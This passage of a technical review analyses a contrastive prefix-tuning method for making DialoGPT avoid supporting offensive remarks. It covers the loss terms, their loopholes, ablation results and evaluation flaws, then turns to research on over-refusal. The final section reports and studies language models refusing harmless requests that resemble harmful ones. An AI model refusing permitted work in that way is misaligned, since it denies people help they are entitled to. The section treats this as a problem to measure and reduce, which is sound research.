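
Under the ordinary loss alone, each prefix would learn only from its own kind of text. Qian and colleagues added a second loss that trains the two prefixes against each other. Let $p(x \mid y)$ be the probability of a text $x$ under the prefix that matches it, and $p(x \mid \bar{y})$ its probability under the opposite prefix. The added loss is

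$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\ln \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x \mid y) + p(x \mid \bar{y})}$$

The added loss is 0.69 if both prefixes make the text equally likely, and falls to 0.29 if the matching prefix makes the text three times as likely as the opposite one does. The total loss is 0.8 times the ordinary loss plus 0.2 times the added loss.

The added loss made GPT-2's text much less toxic. On prompts chosen because they tend to elicit toxic text, the toxicity measured by Google's Perspective was 57.4% without a prefix, 51.7% with a prefix trained only on the ordinary loss, and 21.7% with a prefix trained on both losses. The text also became less natural. Its perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 37 without a prefix to 85 with both losses, although most of that increase also occurred with the ordinary loss alone.

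The method contrasts two prefixes on the same text. It doesn't compare contexts, so it can't train a model to treat offensive and ordinary turns differently.

### The meta prefixes

Stance does have to depend on the user's turn, so Qian and Yan generated a new prefix for every turn. They trained two *meta prefixes*, which have the same size and format as the toxicity prefixes. When DialoGPT processes a meta prefix followed by a user's turn, it outputs another prefix, the *stance prefix*, which then steers the reply.

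The *acceptable* meta prefix stands for the three allowed combinations of turn and reply, and the *violating* one stands for the forbidden combination, a supportive reply to an offensive turn. Each training example is labelled for the offensiveness of the turn, the offensiveness of the reply and the reply's stance, and these labels determine which prefixes the example trains. The table shows this for some invented replies to the previous section's remarks about potholes and immigrants.

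| User's turn | Reply | Meta prefix | Toxicity prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The potholes on my street are a disgrace." | "They really are." | acceptable | non-offensive |
| "The potholes on my street are a disgrace." | "Come on, they're not that bad." | acceptable | non-offensive |
| "The immigrants on my street are a disgrace." | "They've been good neighbours to me." | acceptable | non-offensive |
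| "The immigrants on my street are a disgrace." | "No they aren't, you idiot." | acceptable | offensive |
| "The immigrants on my street are a disgrace." | "I know, right?" | violating | non-offensive |

The last two rows show why the method has two kinds of prefix. "No they aren't, you idiot" is offensive but takes an acceptable stance, while "I know, right?" is polite but takes the forbidden one.

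Suppose a user sends the remark about immigrants to the finished system. The system puts the acceptable meta prefix in front of the remark and runs DialoGPT on both to produce a stance prefix. It adds the non-offensive toxicity prefix to the stance prefix, number by number, and attaches the sum to the remark. It then runs DialoGPT again to write the reply. If training has worked, the reply is unlikely to support the remark, because of the stance prefix, or to contain insults, because of the toxicity prefix.

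For the remark about potholes, the system takes the same steps with the same stored numbers. Only the words of the turn are different, so any difference between the two stance prefixes must come from them. The system therefore needs offensiveness labels only during training. The drawback is that it never produces an explicit judgement. With a classifier, a developer can look up which turns it flagged and make it stricter or more lenient, but here the judgement is spread over half a million numbers.

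Qian and Yan state that the model's output is a prefix of ten positions with 49,152 numbers each, but don't explain how they obtain it. A chapter on the method in Qian's dissertation, *Text Detoxification in Natural Language Processing* (2022), gives the same equations and no further detail. DialoGPT computes keys and values of this size at every position, so Qian and Yan may have taken those from ten positions. These can't be the positions of the meta prefix, because DialoGPT works from left to right and the meta prefix comes before the turn. Anyone rebuilding the method from the text alone would have to guess which positions to use, and the choice affects the size of the distances in the contrastive terms.

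### The language-modelling loss

The first part of the training loss is the ordinary language-modelling loss, except that the probability of each word now also depends on the prefixes that match the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LM} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid r_{<t},\, c,\, t_r,\, k)$$

Here $c$ is the user's turn, the label $t_r$ selects the toxicity prefix, and $k$ selects the meta prefix. For the last row of the table, the loss makes "I know, right?" more probable after the violating meta prefix. The method trains this prefix to produce the forbidden behaviour so that the acceptable meta prefix can be contrasted with it.

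Qian and Yan object that this loss doesn't use the turn's offensiveness label, but the label affects the loss indirectly because it helps determine which meta prefix an example trains. The examples for the acceptable meta prefix therefore already contain the rule. They include supportive replies to ordinary turns but none to offensive turns, so a model can predict the replies slightly better if it distinguishes the two kinds of turn.

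The size of the improvement depends on the mix of examples. Suppose the acceptable meta prefix appears with equal numbers of ordinary turns with supportive replies, ordinary turns with opposing replies and offensive turns with opposing replies. A model that can't distinguish ordinary turns from offensive ones does best by giving opposition a probability of two thirds, and its average loss from uncertainty about the stance is 0.637 nats per reply. A model that can distinguish them gives opposition a probability of one on offensive turns and one half on ordinary turns, which lowers the average loss to 0.462 nats. The reduction of 0.174 nats is about five times the reduction in the earlier example of a chatbot learning from ordinary conversations, but it is still small compared with the 40 nats assumed there for a whole reply.

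### The stance term

The *stance term* applies only to offensive turns. For each one, the system generates two stance prefixes, $g_A(c)$ with the acceptable meta prefix and $g_V(c)$ with the violating one. The loss is high if they are close together:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(m - \lVert g_A(c) - g_V(c) \rVert,\; 0\big)^2$$

The vertical bars denote the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries, and $m$ is the margin. The term is zero for ordinary turns, since no stance towards them is forbidden and the violating meta prefix therefore has nothing to represent.

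The term is meant to keep the two meta prefixes from becoming interchangeable. If they generated the same stance prefix for an offensive turn, the model would have to predict "I know, right?" and "They've been good neighbours to me" from identical information. The term doesn't need a pair of opposing replies to the same remark, because the system can apply both meta prefixes to any offensive turn in the data. The term contrasts replies within one context, so it can't create a context gap by itself.

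### The context term

The *context term* contrasts the two contexts, using only the acceptable meta prefix. Let $\bar{g}_{\text{off}}$ be the average of the stance prefixes $g_A(c)$ over offensive turns and $\bar{g}_{\text{ord}}$ the average over ordinary ones. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \max\big(m - \lVert \bar{g}_{\text{off}} - \bar{g}_{\text{ord}} \rVert,\; 0\big)^2$$

This term would reach its maximum, $m^2$, if the acceptable meta prefix generated the same stance prefix for every turn. It therefore penalises the internal counterpart of blanket behaviour. It also uses the offensiveness label directly, because the label determines which average each turn is included in.

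Both terms use a margin of 0.8, and the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{LM} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_s + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

For example, if the two averages are 0.5 apart, the context term is $(0.8 - 0.5)^2 = 0.09$ and adds $0.4 \times 0.09 = 0.036$ to the total. It adds 0.256 if the averages are equal and nothing if they are at least 0.8 apart.

Most of the language-modelling loss of 40 has nothing to do with offensiveness, so it is fairer to compare these numbers with the part that depends on distinguishing the contexts. In the example above, that part was 0.174 nats, or 0.087 after weighting. The context term rewards a separation with up to 0.256, about three times as much. If the software, as is common, averages the language-modelling loss over the words of a reply instead of summing it, the ratio for a ten-word reply is closer to thirty.

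### The training data

The examples come from ToxiChat, a dataset by Baheti and colleagues. Qian and Yan used only the last comment of each thread as the user's turn, so the system receives none of the earlier conversation. They used the replies that DialoGPT and GPT-3 had generated for the dataset, not those written by Reddit users.

Qian and Yan dropped neutral replies because this worked better in preliminary experiments than counting them as unsupportive. Counting them that way would have fit the method, which distinguishes only support from its absence, but it made it harder for the prefix-based models to distinguish stances. They then balanced the data by oversampling (repeating examples of the rarer kinds), which gave 1,000 training examples. They used another 300 examples for development and 300 for testing.

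Once the neutral replies are dropped, every acceptable reply to an offensive remark in the training data disagrees with it. The model is therefore trained to contradict offensive remarks, not merely to withhold support, even though the rule also allows it to ask a question or change the subject.

The small number of examples also makes memorisation a concern. Training ran for 30,000 steps with 16 examples each, so each of the 1,000 examples in the dataset appeared about 480 times on average, and some were copies of each other. A model can lower all three losses on such a dataset partly by memorising which remarks are labelled offensive.

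### What the formulas guarantee

Qian and Yan explain what each contrastive term is meant to achieve, but they don't examine whether a model could bring the terms to zero in some other way. The formulas allow several other ways, but this is a mathematical result rather than an experimental one, so it doesn't show what DialoGPT actually learned.

The context term constrains only averages. Suppose the acceptable meta prefix generates the same stance prefix for all ordinary turns and for seven of eight offensive turns, but generates one 6.4 away from the others for the eighth. The average for offensive turns then moves by 6.4 / 8 = 0.8. This reaches the margin, so the loss is zero even though the system treats seven of the eight offensive turns exactly like ordinary ones. For example, it might respond only to one conspicuous slur.

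The opposite error is also possible. If half of the offensive turns move by 5 in one direction and half by 5 in the opposite direction, every offensive turn is far from the ordinary ones, but their average hasn't moved and the penalty is at its maximum. A system that had learned to answer threats in one way and insults in another could produce this pattern.

Training may not reach such extremes. The gradient of the context term pushes the stance prefix of every offensive turn in the same direction and with the same strength, so it doesn't favour moving a single turn a long way. However, all the stance prefixes come from one meta prefix, so training can't adjust them separately, and changing the meta prefix will move some turns more than others. The push also stops for all turns as soon as their average reaches the margin, including those that have hardly moved.

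A developer could close this loophole by measuring each offensive turn's distance from the ordinary average and applying the margin to each distance. In the eight-turn example, seven turns would then incur the full penalty of 0.64, and the mean penalty would be 0.56 instead of zero.

The margin may also be too small. If the distance runs over all 491,520 entries of a prefix, a distance of 0.8 means that entries typically differ by $0.8 / \sqrt{491{,}520}$, or about 0.001. Differences this small might not noticeably affect the reply. They could also arise without any learning, because stance prefixes vary from turn to turn. If their entries typically differed by 0.01 between any two turns, the prefixes would be 7 apart, almost nine times the margin.

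Averaging removes some of this variation, but perhaps not enough. The formulas define the averages over the whole training set, which would mean generating a thousand stance prefixes at every step. Qian and Yan more likely averaged over the 16 examples of the current step. If eight of these are offensive turns and eight are ordinary, chance alone will make the two averages differ by about half the typical distance between a single stance prefix and the overall mean. If that typical distance were 1.6, or 0.002 per entry, the difference would reach the margin even if the prefixes had no link to offensiveness.

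Indirect evidence suggests that the context term was not zero from the start. Qian and Yan used the same random seed throughout, and training without the term produced a clearly different system, as the next section describes. If the term had always been zero, it would have had no gradient, and removing it should have changed very little. The stance prefixes may therefore have been more alike at first than keys and values taken straight from the model, or the code may scale the distance in some way.

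A large distance doesn't guarantee a difference in behaviour either. When the model attends to a prefix, it sums the contributions of the ten positions, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping the contents of two positions in every layer therefore changes the prefix numerically but leaves the replies exactly the same. Since the system adds the same toxicity prefix in both contexts, the distance between two stance prefixes equals the distance between the combined prefixes that steer the replies. In principle, the combined prefixes for offensive and ordinary turns could contain the same ten columns of numbers in a different order. The context term would then be zero even though the contexts had no effect on the model's behaviour.

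The stance term also has a loophole, because it measures the distance to a component that the finished system doesn't use. Training can satisfy the term entirely by moving the stance prefixes of the violating meta prefix, leaving the acceptable ones where they were. After training, the developer keeps only the acceptable meta prefix and the non-offensive toxicity prefix, together about 0.3% of DialoGPT's size. Qian and Yan advise discarding the violating meta prefix and the offensive toxicity prefix, which could be used to generate offensive or supportive replies.

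### Which difference, and in which direction

Only the language-modelling loss determines which behaviour belongs to which context, through the labelled replies in the data. The two contrastive terms cannot do this because they use distances, which have no sign.

In their GPT-2 experiments, Qian and colleagues tested a version of their method without such guidance, for unlabelled text. It applied a margin term with the same formula to the probabilities that a text belongs to one prefix or to its opposite. The term reduced the toxicity of the output from 60.1% to 17.6%. For sentiment, it raised the share of suitable texts from 64.1% to 77.6% when the target was positive but lowered it from 54.9% to 40.7% when the target was negative, so the gain and the loss almost cancelled out. The researchers suspect that the system had sorted the texts by some criterion other than sentiment. In that case,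 a contrastive term makes the two groups more distinct but doesn't make them match positive and negative sentiment.

The method for user turns has labels and is less prone to this problem, although its unmatched groups of turns still make shortcuts possible.

That experiment also shows an advantage of comparing probabilities. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a developer can tell whether a given margin is strict or lenient, whereas distances between prefixes have no upper limit.

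Finally, Qian and Yan want to preserve DialoGPT's original behaviour on ordinary turns, but their loss, unlike that of López-Ávila and colleagues, has no penalty for departing from it. The context term is equally satisfied whether the offensive turns move away from the ordinary ones or the ordinary turns move away from the offensive ones. The replies that DialoGPT wrote for the dataset may help preserve this behaviour, but only partly, because Qian and Yan had removed the neutral ones.

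### Code and later uses

Qian and Yan deposited a software archive with the published paper. The archive should show how the system obtains a stance prefix and whether the averages cover a single step or the whole training set, so it is the place to start for anyone who wants to reuse the method.

*Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation* (2021) had already made prefixes depend on the input, by combining a fixed prefix for a task with others that vary with additional information about each input. This method improved on ordinary prefixes in tasks such as summarising news and turning data into text, while adding less than 2% to the model's parameters. Qian and Yan's system instead has to infer the relevant information, the offensiveness of the turn, from the turn itself.

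*Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) later tested the toxicity prefixes' training method, which contrasts two prefixes on the same text. It used GPT-2 Medium, which is the same size as Qian and Yan's DialoGPT. For sentiment, the generated texts scored 71.94 for relevance to the target with ordinary prefixes and 78.73 with contrastive ones. Adding the contrastive loss to the study's own method raised its score from 80.33 to 88.95. For topics, ordinary prefixes already scored 84.75, and the contrastive loss added a point or less.

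The stance and context terms seem to have had no such successors, and no published work appears to have applied them to a newer model. A newer model would need a new margin. For example, in a model with 32 layers and keys and values of 4,096 numbers, a prefix of ten positions has about 2.6 million entries. The same difference per entry would produce a distance 2.3 times as large as in DialoGPT, so a margin of 0.8 would be even easier to reach.

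## What happened when Qian and Yan removed each term

To find out what the two contrastive terms do in practice, Qian and Yan trained four versions of their chatbot: with both terms, without the stance term, without the context term, and with neither. They concluded that both terms are critical. Their averages support a narrower conclusion, that the terms kept the chatbot's replies to ordinary remarks close to what they had been before training but did little to make it treat offensive remarks differently.

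### The test

The test set contains 300 user turns from ToxiChat. About 110 must be offensive and 190 ordinary, because only that mix makes the published toxicity scores for each context consistent with the overall scores. Each version of the model generated ten replies to every turn. All training runs used the same random seed, which determines random choices such as the order of the training examples.

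Software scored all the replies. Google's Perspective rated self-toxicity, so nobody can repeat this part of the test once the service closes. Qian and Yan measured stance with an online classifier. According to GATE Cloud's *Stance Classification*, it gives each reply four scores, for support, denial, query and comment, which add up to 1. The levels below are averages of these scores, so a support level of 0.25 doesn't mean exactly a quarter of the replies were supportive.

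The stance classifier is the weakest part of the test. Li and Scarton (2020), in *Revisiting Rumour Stance Classification*, trained it on tweets that respond to rumours. Two versions reached F1 scores of only 0.56 and 0.57, averaged over the four stances. Such classifiers also make little use of the remark that a reply responds to. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, blanked out that remark for a newer classifier of the same kind. 70% of the classifier's denials and 40% of its supports stayed the same, even on replies whose stance people couldn't judge without the remark.

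Some replies would also be hard for a person to label. When a user wrote "i'll kill them again", the full system offered to teach the user "how to how to deal with a situation like this".

These weaknesses affect all the versions, so they matter less for comparing versions than for judging any one of them. But they could hide a context gap. This classifier detected almost no gap in the original DialoGPT, where Baheti and colleagues' human annotators had found a large one in the wrong direction.

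### How stance shift works

On ordinary turns, the system should take the same stances as the original DialoGPT. Qian and Yan measure departures from this with the *stance shift*:

$$\text{stance shift} = \sum_{y} \left| s_y - s_y^{0} \right|$$

Here $y$ runs over the four stances, $s_y$ is the trained system's score for stance $y$, and $s_y^0$ is the original DialoGPT's score for it. A three-way version first adds the scores for query and comment, since both are roughly neutral.

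The formula is for a single reply, but the detailed results show that Qian and Yan applied it to averages over all replies. On ordinary turns, the full system averaged 0.262 for support, 0.235 for denial, 0.305 for comment and 0.197 for query. DialoGPT averaged 0.262, 0.226, 0.350 and 0.162. The differences are 0, 0.009, 0.045 and 0.035, which add up to the published shift of 0.089. The same calculation gives the published figure for every other system in the test.

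Opposite changes cancel out in an average. Suppose a system denied half of the ordinary remarks that DialoGPT had supported, and supported an equal number that DialoGPT had denied. Its stance shift would be zero, although its behaviour had changed a great deal. Comparing single replies would be too strict, however, because DialoGPT's replies are partly random and may take different stances towards the same remark. A better measure would average the ten replies to each turn and then compare the systems turn by turn.

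Chance alone also produces some stance shift, since absolute differences can't be negative. If we assume that scores for replies to the same turn have a standard deviation of 0.3, two sets of replies from the unchanged DialoGPT would show a four-way shift of about 0.03. The full system's four-way shift of 0.089 is clearly larger, but its three-way shift of 0.019 is no more than chance would produce.

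### Results for the four versions

| Version | Four-way stance shift, ordinary turns | Three-way stance shift, ordinary turns | Support for offensive turns | Self-toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DialoGPT | – | – | 0.253 | 0.156 | 110 |
| Both terms | 0.089 | 0.019 | 0.225 | 0.157 | 157 |
| Without the stance term | 0.132 | 0.042 | 0.219 | 0.149 | 156 |
| Without the context term | 0.135 | 0.113 | 0.225 | 0.171 | 455 |
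| Without both | 0.184 | 0.138 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 431 |

The full system supported offensive remarks about 11% less than DialoGPT did, and it had the smallest stance shift. Its self-toxicity was the same as DialoGPT's, so the toxicity prefix did not reduce it overall.

Qian and Yan focus on the stance shift. They argue that a system without the context term ignores whether a turn is offensive, and therefore denies more and supports less in both contexts. They add that removing the stance term as well makes this worse.

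The claim about denial is right. When Qian and Yan removed the context term, the average denial score rose from 0.235 to 0.283 on ordinary turns and from 0.292 to 0.331 on offensive ones. The support score hardly changed, falling from 0.262 to 0.253 on ordinary turns and staying at 0.225 on offensive ones.

There is little evidence that the stance term is critical. Removing it alone slightly lowered self-toxicity and support for offensive remarks, both improvements, and left perplexity unchanged. The four-way stance shift increased by 0.043 because the system asked more questions and gave less support on ordinary turns, but the three-way shift was still only 0.042.

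### The context gap in each version

Qian and Yan don't report context gaps, but we can calculate them by subtraction. In the next table, the support gap is support for ordinary turns minus support for offensive ones, and the denial gap is denial of offensive turns minus denial of ordinary ones. A positive gap means the difference is in the desired direction. The last three rows are systems that Qian and Yan built for comparison.

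| System | Support, ordinary | Support, offensive | Support gap | Denial, ordinary | Denial, offensive | Denial gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DialoGPT | 0.262 | 0.253 | 0.009 | 0.226 | 0.261 | 0.035 |
| Both terms | 0.262 | 0.225 | 0.037 | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.057 |
| Without the stance term | 0.241 | 0.219 | 0.022 | 0.230 | 0.281 | 0.051 |
| Without the context term | 0.253 | 0.225 | 0.028 | 0.283 | 0.331 | 0.048 |
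| Without both | 0.221 | 0.200 | 0.021 | 0.295 | 0.346 | 0.051 |
| Plain prefix-tuning | 0.369 | 0.323 | 0.046 | 0.247 | 0.314 | 0.067 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 0.355 | 0.324 | 0.031 | 0.259 | 0.313 | 0.054 |
| Classify, then generate | 0.403 | 0.315 | 0.088 | 0.228 | 0.317 | 0.089 |

The full method widened DialoGPT's support gap by 0.028. The version without either term widened it by 0.012, so the contrastive terms account for the other 0.016. For denial, the full method widened the gap by 0.022, and the terms account for only 0.006 of this.

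The version without the context term had a denial gap of 0.048, which is wider than DialoGPT's and not much narrower than the full method's. These numbers don't fit the claim that the system ignores offensiveness without that term.

The context term lowered denial by nearly the same amount in both contexts, although it was meant to separate them. Adding it to the version with neither term lowered denial by 0.065 on both ordinary and offensive turns. Adding it to the version that already had the stance term lowered denial by 0.048 on ordinary turns and 0.039 on offensive ones. The formula allows this because it requires only that the average internal states differ between contexts, not that the replies do.

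It is uncertain whether the terms widened the gap at all. Qian and Yan give no intervals, but a rough one is possible. For each turn $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the full system's average support score minus that of the version without either term. The terms' effect on the support gap is then the average of $\delta_i$ over the ordinary turns minus its average over the offensive turns, with a standard error of

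$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{ord}}^2}{190} + \frac{s_{\text{off}}^2}{110}}$$

where $s_{\text{ord}}$ and $s_{\text{off}}$ are the standard deviations of $\delta_i$ in the two contexts. If single scores again have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over ten replies varies by about 0.095, and the difference between two such averages by 0.13. The standard error is then 0.016, as large as the estimated effect. The data are therefore compatible with no effect on the gap, and also with one about three times as large as the estimate. This calculation doesn't include variation between training runs, which would widen the range further.

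### The three baselines

The simplest baseline, plain prefix-tuning, has one fixed prefix. Qian and Yan trained it only on safe examples, meaning replies that were neither offensive nor supportive of an offensive turn. The second baseline trains a safe prefix and an unsafe prefix against each other. The third, the alternative with a separate classifier, uses only a toxicity prefix when the classifier finds no offence, and otherwise adds a prefix for unsupportive replies.

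The third baseline shows why researchers should report both levels and gaps. It has the widest gaps in the table between ordinary and offensive remarks, for both support and denial, yet it supported offensive remarks more than the original DialoGPT did (0.315 against 0.253). Its support gap is wide because its support for ordinary remarks rose even more, from 0.262 to 0.403. Levels alone can also mislead. The version without either contrastive term supported offensive remarks least, but partly because it supported everything less.

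Qian and Yan say the third baseline performed poorly because the toxicity prefix made replies more supportive, even though they had balanced its training data, and because the classifier made mistakes. Its accuracy of 78.7% and F1 score of 70.9% imply that it caught about 78 of the 110 offensive turns in the test (71%) and wrongly flagged about 32 of the 190 ordinary ones (17%).

A classifier with these error rates is still useful. When a system uses it to switch between two behaviours, the errors reduce the context gap to 0.54 (0.71 − 0.17) times the difference between those behaviours.

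A fairer version of this baseline would leave DialoGPT unchanged when the classifier finds no offence, and switch to the system without either contrastive term when it does. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to how the two systems respond, support for offensive turns would be 0.71 × 0.200 + 0.29 × 0.253, or about 0.215. Support for ordinary turns would be about 0.255, and the four-way stance shift about 0.03. This baseline would beat the full method on both of Qian and Yan's stance measures, though the high perplexity of the version without either term would be a drawback. It would also need the separate classifier that they wanted to avoid, but their results don't show that avoiding it improves control.

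The contrastive terms were probably not the only reason the full system stayed close to DialoGPT on ordinary turns. Qian and Yan had removed neutral replies from the training data for all the prefixes. On ordinary turns, the combined score for comment and query was 0.512 for DialoGPT and between 0.369 and 0.386 for the three baselines, but it was 0.502 for the full system and still 0.484 for the version without either contrastive term. Something else in the design, perhaps the new prefix that the system generates for each turn, must have preserved most of the neutral replies.

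### The jump in perplexity

Removing the context term nearly tripled perplexity, from 157 to 455. This is the largest effect in the ablation, and it can't be predicted from the formula. Qian and Yan suggest that without the term, training doesn't make full use of the examples with ordinary turns, which makes the replies less fluent.

This explanation is doubtful. The language-modelling loss covers the replies to ordinary turns in every version, and training repeated the average example about 480 times. The context term uses only the users' turns, not the replies, so it can't directly teach the system to write fluently. Plain prefix-tuning has no context term either, and its perplexity was 162.

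Alternatively, a few strange replies may have raised the average. If 99% of replies averaged 157 and the other 1% had a perplexity of 30,000, the overall mean would be about 455. Values this extreme are plausible because perplexity is very unstable for short texts, and chatbot replies are often short. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured the perplexity of well-written Wikipedia sentences and found a mean of 412 with a standard deviation of 3,546. In a slightly different set of sentences, removing only the last punctuation mark raised the mean from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. The median perplexity of the replies would show whether most of them had become less fluent or only a few.

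Training may also have gone wrong by chance. The two versions without the context term both had high perplexity, but they shared a seed, so they aren't independent observations and may have gone wrong in the same way.

High perplexity doesn't always mean poor text. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) describes a model whose perplexity was about twice a competitor's, although people rated its text as more fluent. The paper attributes part of such increases to the unusual task of continuing a toxic prompt in a non-toxic way. The task can't explain the jump here, since it was the same for all four versions.

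If the replies really were garbled, a stance classifier trained on real tweets may have scored them arbitrarily, so the higher denial scores without the context term could be an artefact. Reading a hundred replies from each version would probably settle this.

### What a sound ablation would need

The first requirement is several training runs for each version. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the technique that Qian and Yan build on, prefixes with random starting values performed poorly when training data were scarce, and their results varied widely. Larger models can be steadier. In *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026), the standard deviation for trained input vectors over three seeds was at most 0.015 for a model with 9 billion parameters, but reached 0.09 for one with 1 billion. DialoGPT is even smaller.

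Safety measurements also vary between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model five times on the same data. It complied with 73% to 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Using one seed was common when Qian and Yan did their work. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) cites a count in which 24 of 85 language processing papers used only one.

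The number of runs needed depends on how much the gap varies from run to run. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.016 at the usual 5% significance level takes six or seven runs of each version if the gap has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, and about 25 if the standard deviation is 0.02. DialoGPT is small enough that either is practical today.

Each result also needs a confidence interval, calculated with the turn as the unit. Ten replies to the same remark aren't independent, so counting 3,000 replies separately would overstate the precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the correction for such groups. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the correction tripled the standard error. Comparing two systems on the same turns, as in the formula above, narrows the interval without requiring more data.

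More replies per turn would also help. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the models' answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. Under the assumptions above, using 80 replies per turn instead of ten would reduce the standard error from 0.016 to 0.006. A researcher could also measure the stance shift that arises by chance, instead of guessing that it is 0.03, by scoring two separate sets of replies from the unchanged DialoGPT. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test.

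The results should cover all four cells of the rule for every version and for the original model. Qian and Yan helpfully published enough detail to work this out, but their main table gives stance shift for ordinary turns and support for offensive ones, and nobody can calculate a context gap from those two numbers. People should also label a sample of replies from each cell to check whether the classifier's error rates differ between the two contexts.

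Finally, the comparison needs a control with equal data, like the one in the J-ICL experiments. The version without either term is that control for the contrastive terms, since it uses the same examples and prefixes. The baselines are not, because plain prefix-tuning did not use the unsafe examples, and the full method started from toxicity prefixes already trained for 30,000 steps.

A further control would keep the context term but shuffle its offensiveness labels, so that the term pushes apart two random groups of turns. If stance shift and perplexity stayed as low as with the real labels, the term's benefits would not come from recognising offensive remarks. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) is a good example of how to report such a control. It gives results for a small GPT-2 model over five seeds, in three conditions that should change the model's grammatical preferences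 and a control that shouldn't. The strongest condition produced a shift of 0.73 (standard deviation 0.07), and the control produced a shift of 0.03 (standard deviation 0.03).

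## Separating harmful from harmless-looking requests before refusal training

More recent work applies the same idea to refusals in newer models, where the two contexts are harmful and harmless requests. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, a problem called over-refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Their method, DCR (Discernment via Contrastive Refinement), pushes apart the model's internal states for harmful and harmless-looking requests before the model learns to refuse.

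### Why refusals spread

Lu and colleagues explain over-refusal as a side effect of training, because a training step on one prompt changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts. Suppose a very simple model computes a refusal score by adding one weight for each feature of a request. "How do I kill my neighbour?" has two features, the word "kill" and a human target, while a question about killing a Python process has only the first. If a training step on the neighbour question raises both weights by 0.1, that question's refusal score rises by 0.2. The Python question's score rises by 0.1, although the model never trained on it. A question about hurricanes has neither feature, so its score stays the same.

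For small steps, a large model behaves in much the same way. Let $z(x)$ be the model's score for refusing prompt $x$, and let the gradient $\nabla_\theta z(x)$ list how strongly each weight affects that score. In simplified form, a step that trains the model to refuse $x$ changes the score of another prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta z(x') \approx \eta\, a\; \nabla_\theta z(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta z(x)$$

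where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $a$ is how strongly the loss pushes the score of $x$ upwards. The dot product is large when the two prompts depend on the same weights. In the example above, it is 2 for the neighbour question with itself, 1 for the Python question and 0 for the hurricane question.

Lu and colleagues estimated this similarity for the first word of the reply, using 25 harmful and 25 harmless-looking prompts from XSTest and 25 ordinary instructions. The similarity between harmful and harmless-looking prompts was high and stayed high throughout ordinary fine-tuning. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports a related pattern, in which models refuse harmless requests more often when those requests produce internal states close to cues learned from harmful ones.

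Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tested the account more directly on Gemma-7B and two Llama-2 chat models. They used gradients to predict how one training step on harmful prompts would change the model's preference for refusing each of 200 harmless-looking prompts, then took the step and measured the change. The correlation between prediction and outcome was only 0.24 to 0.37, so the gradient account explains some of the variation but leaves much of it unexplained, even over a single step.

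Refusals are so repetitive that training on them pushes the weights in similar directions whatever the prompt is, and separating the prompts may not prevent this. In Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gradients' energy (their total squared size) lay in the ten strongest directions. The share was 78% for harmful prompts paired with refusals, 57% for ordinary instructions paired with the same refusals, and 29% for ordinary instructions paired with helpful replies. Kim and Kim changed the replies rather than separating the prompts. They found that training on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal statements, reduced false refusals while preserving safety.

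### The two stages of DCR

In the first stage, Lu and colleagues used 250 harmless-looking prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. The contrastive term needs only the prompts and their group labels. It acts on the internal states at a middle layer (layer 13 in Qwen2.5-7B), and later layers stay frozen. A second term with a very small weight helps preserve the model's general ability. This stage takes less than a minute.

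The second stage is ordinary safety fine-tuning, which took about 21 minutes for the same model. The model trains on 20,000 everyday instructions with normal replies and 1,000 further harmful prompts with refusals. If the first stage has worked, the refusals should no longer spread to harmless-looking prompts.

The contrastive term is *Circle loss*, which originated in image recognition. It compares prompts by the cosine similarity $s$ of their internal states, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With the margin of 0.25 that Lu and colleagues chose, two prompts from the same group should have a similarity of at least 0.75, and two from different groups at most 0.25. For one prompt, the loss is

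$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{p} e^{16\,\max(0.75 - s_p,\,0)^2} \sum_{n} e^{16\,\max(s_n - 0.25,\,0)^2}\Big)$$

where $p$ runs over the other prompts in its group and $n$ over the prompts in the opposite group.

The exponentials make training concentrate on the pairs furthest from their targets. A harmful and a harmless-looking prompt with a similarity of 0.75 contribute $e^4$, or about 55, to the second sum. At a similarity of 0.5 they contribute 2.7, and at 0.25 or below, 1. Once every pair has met its target, the gradient is zero, as with the margin loss of Hadsell and colleagues.

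Circle loss avoids two weaknesses of Qian and Yan's context term because it compares individual prompts instead of group averages and uses a similarity with a fixed range. But neither term determines which group the model should refuse; the second stage does that.

### From internal states to gradients

The contrastive term changes internal states, but the explanation of over-refusal is about gradients. Lu and colleagues connect the two with a proposition that the gradient similarity of two prompts can't exceed a constant times a weighted similarity of their middle-layer states, plus a small error. Pushing the states apart would then limit how far refusals can spread.

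The proposition rests on four assumptions. The later layers must not be too sensitive to small changes in the middle-layer state. The gradients of the earlier layers must be approximately a linear function of that state. The later layers must stay frozen or nearly so, and their weights must have a limited effect on the output.
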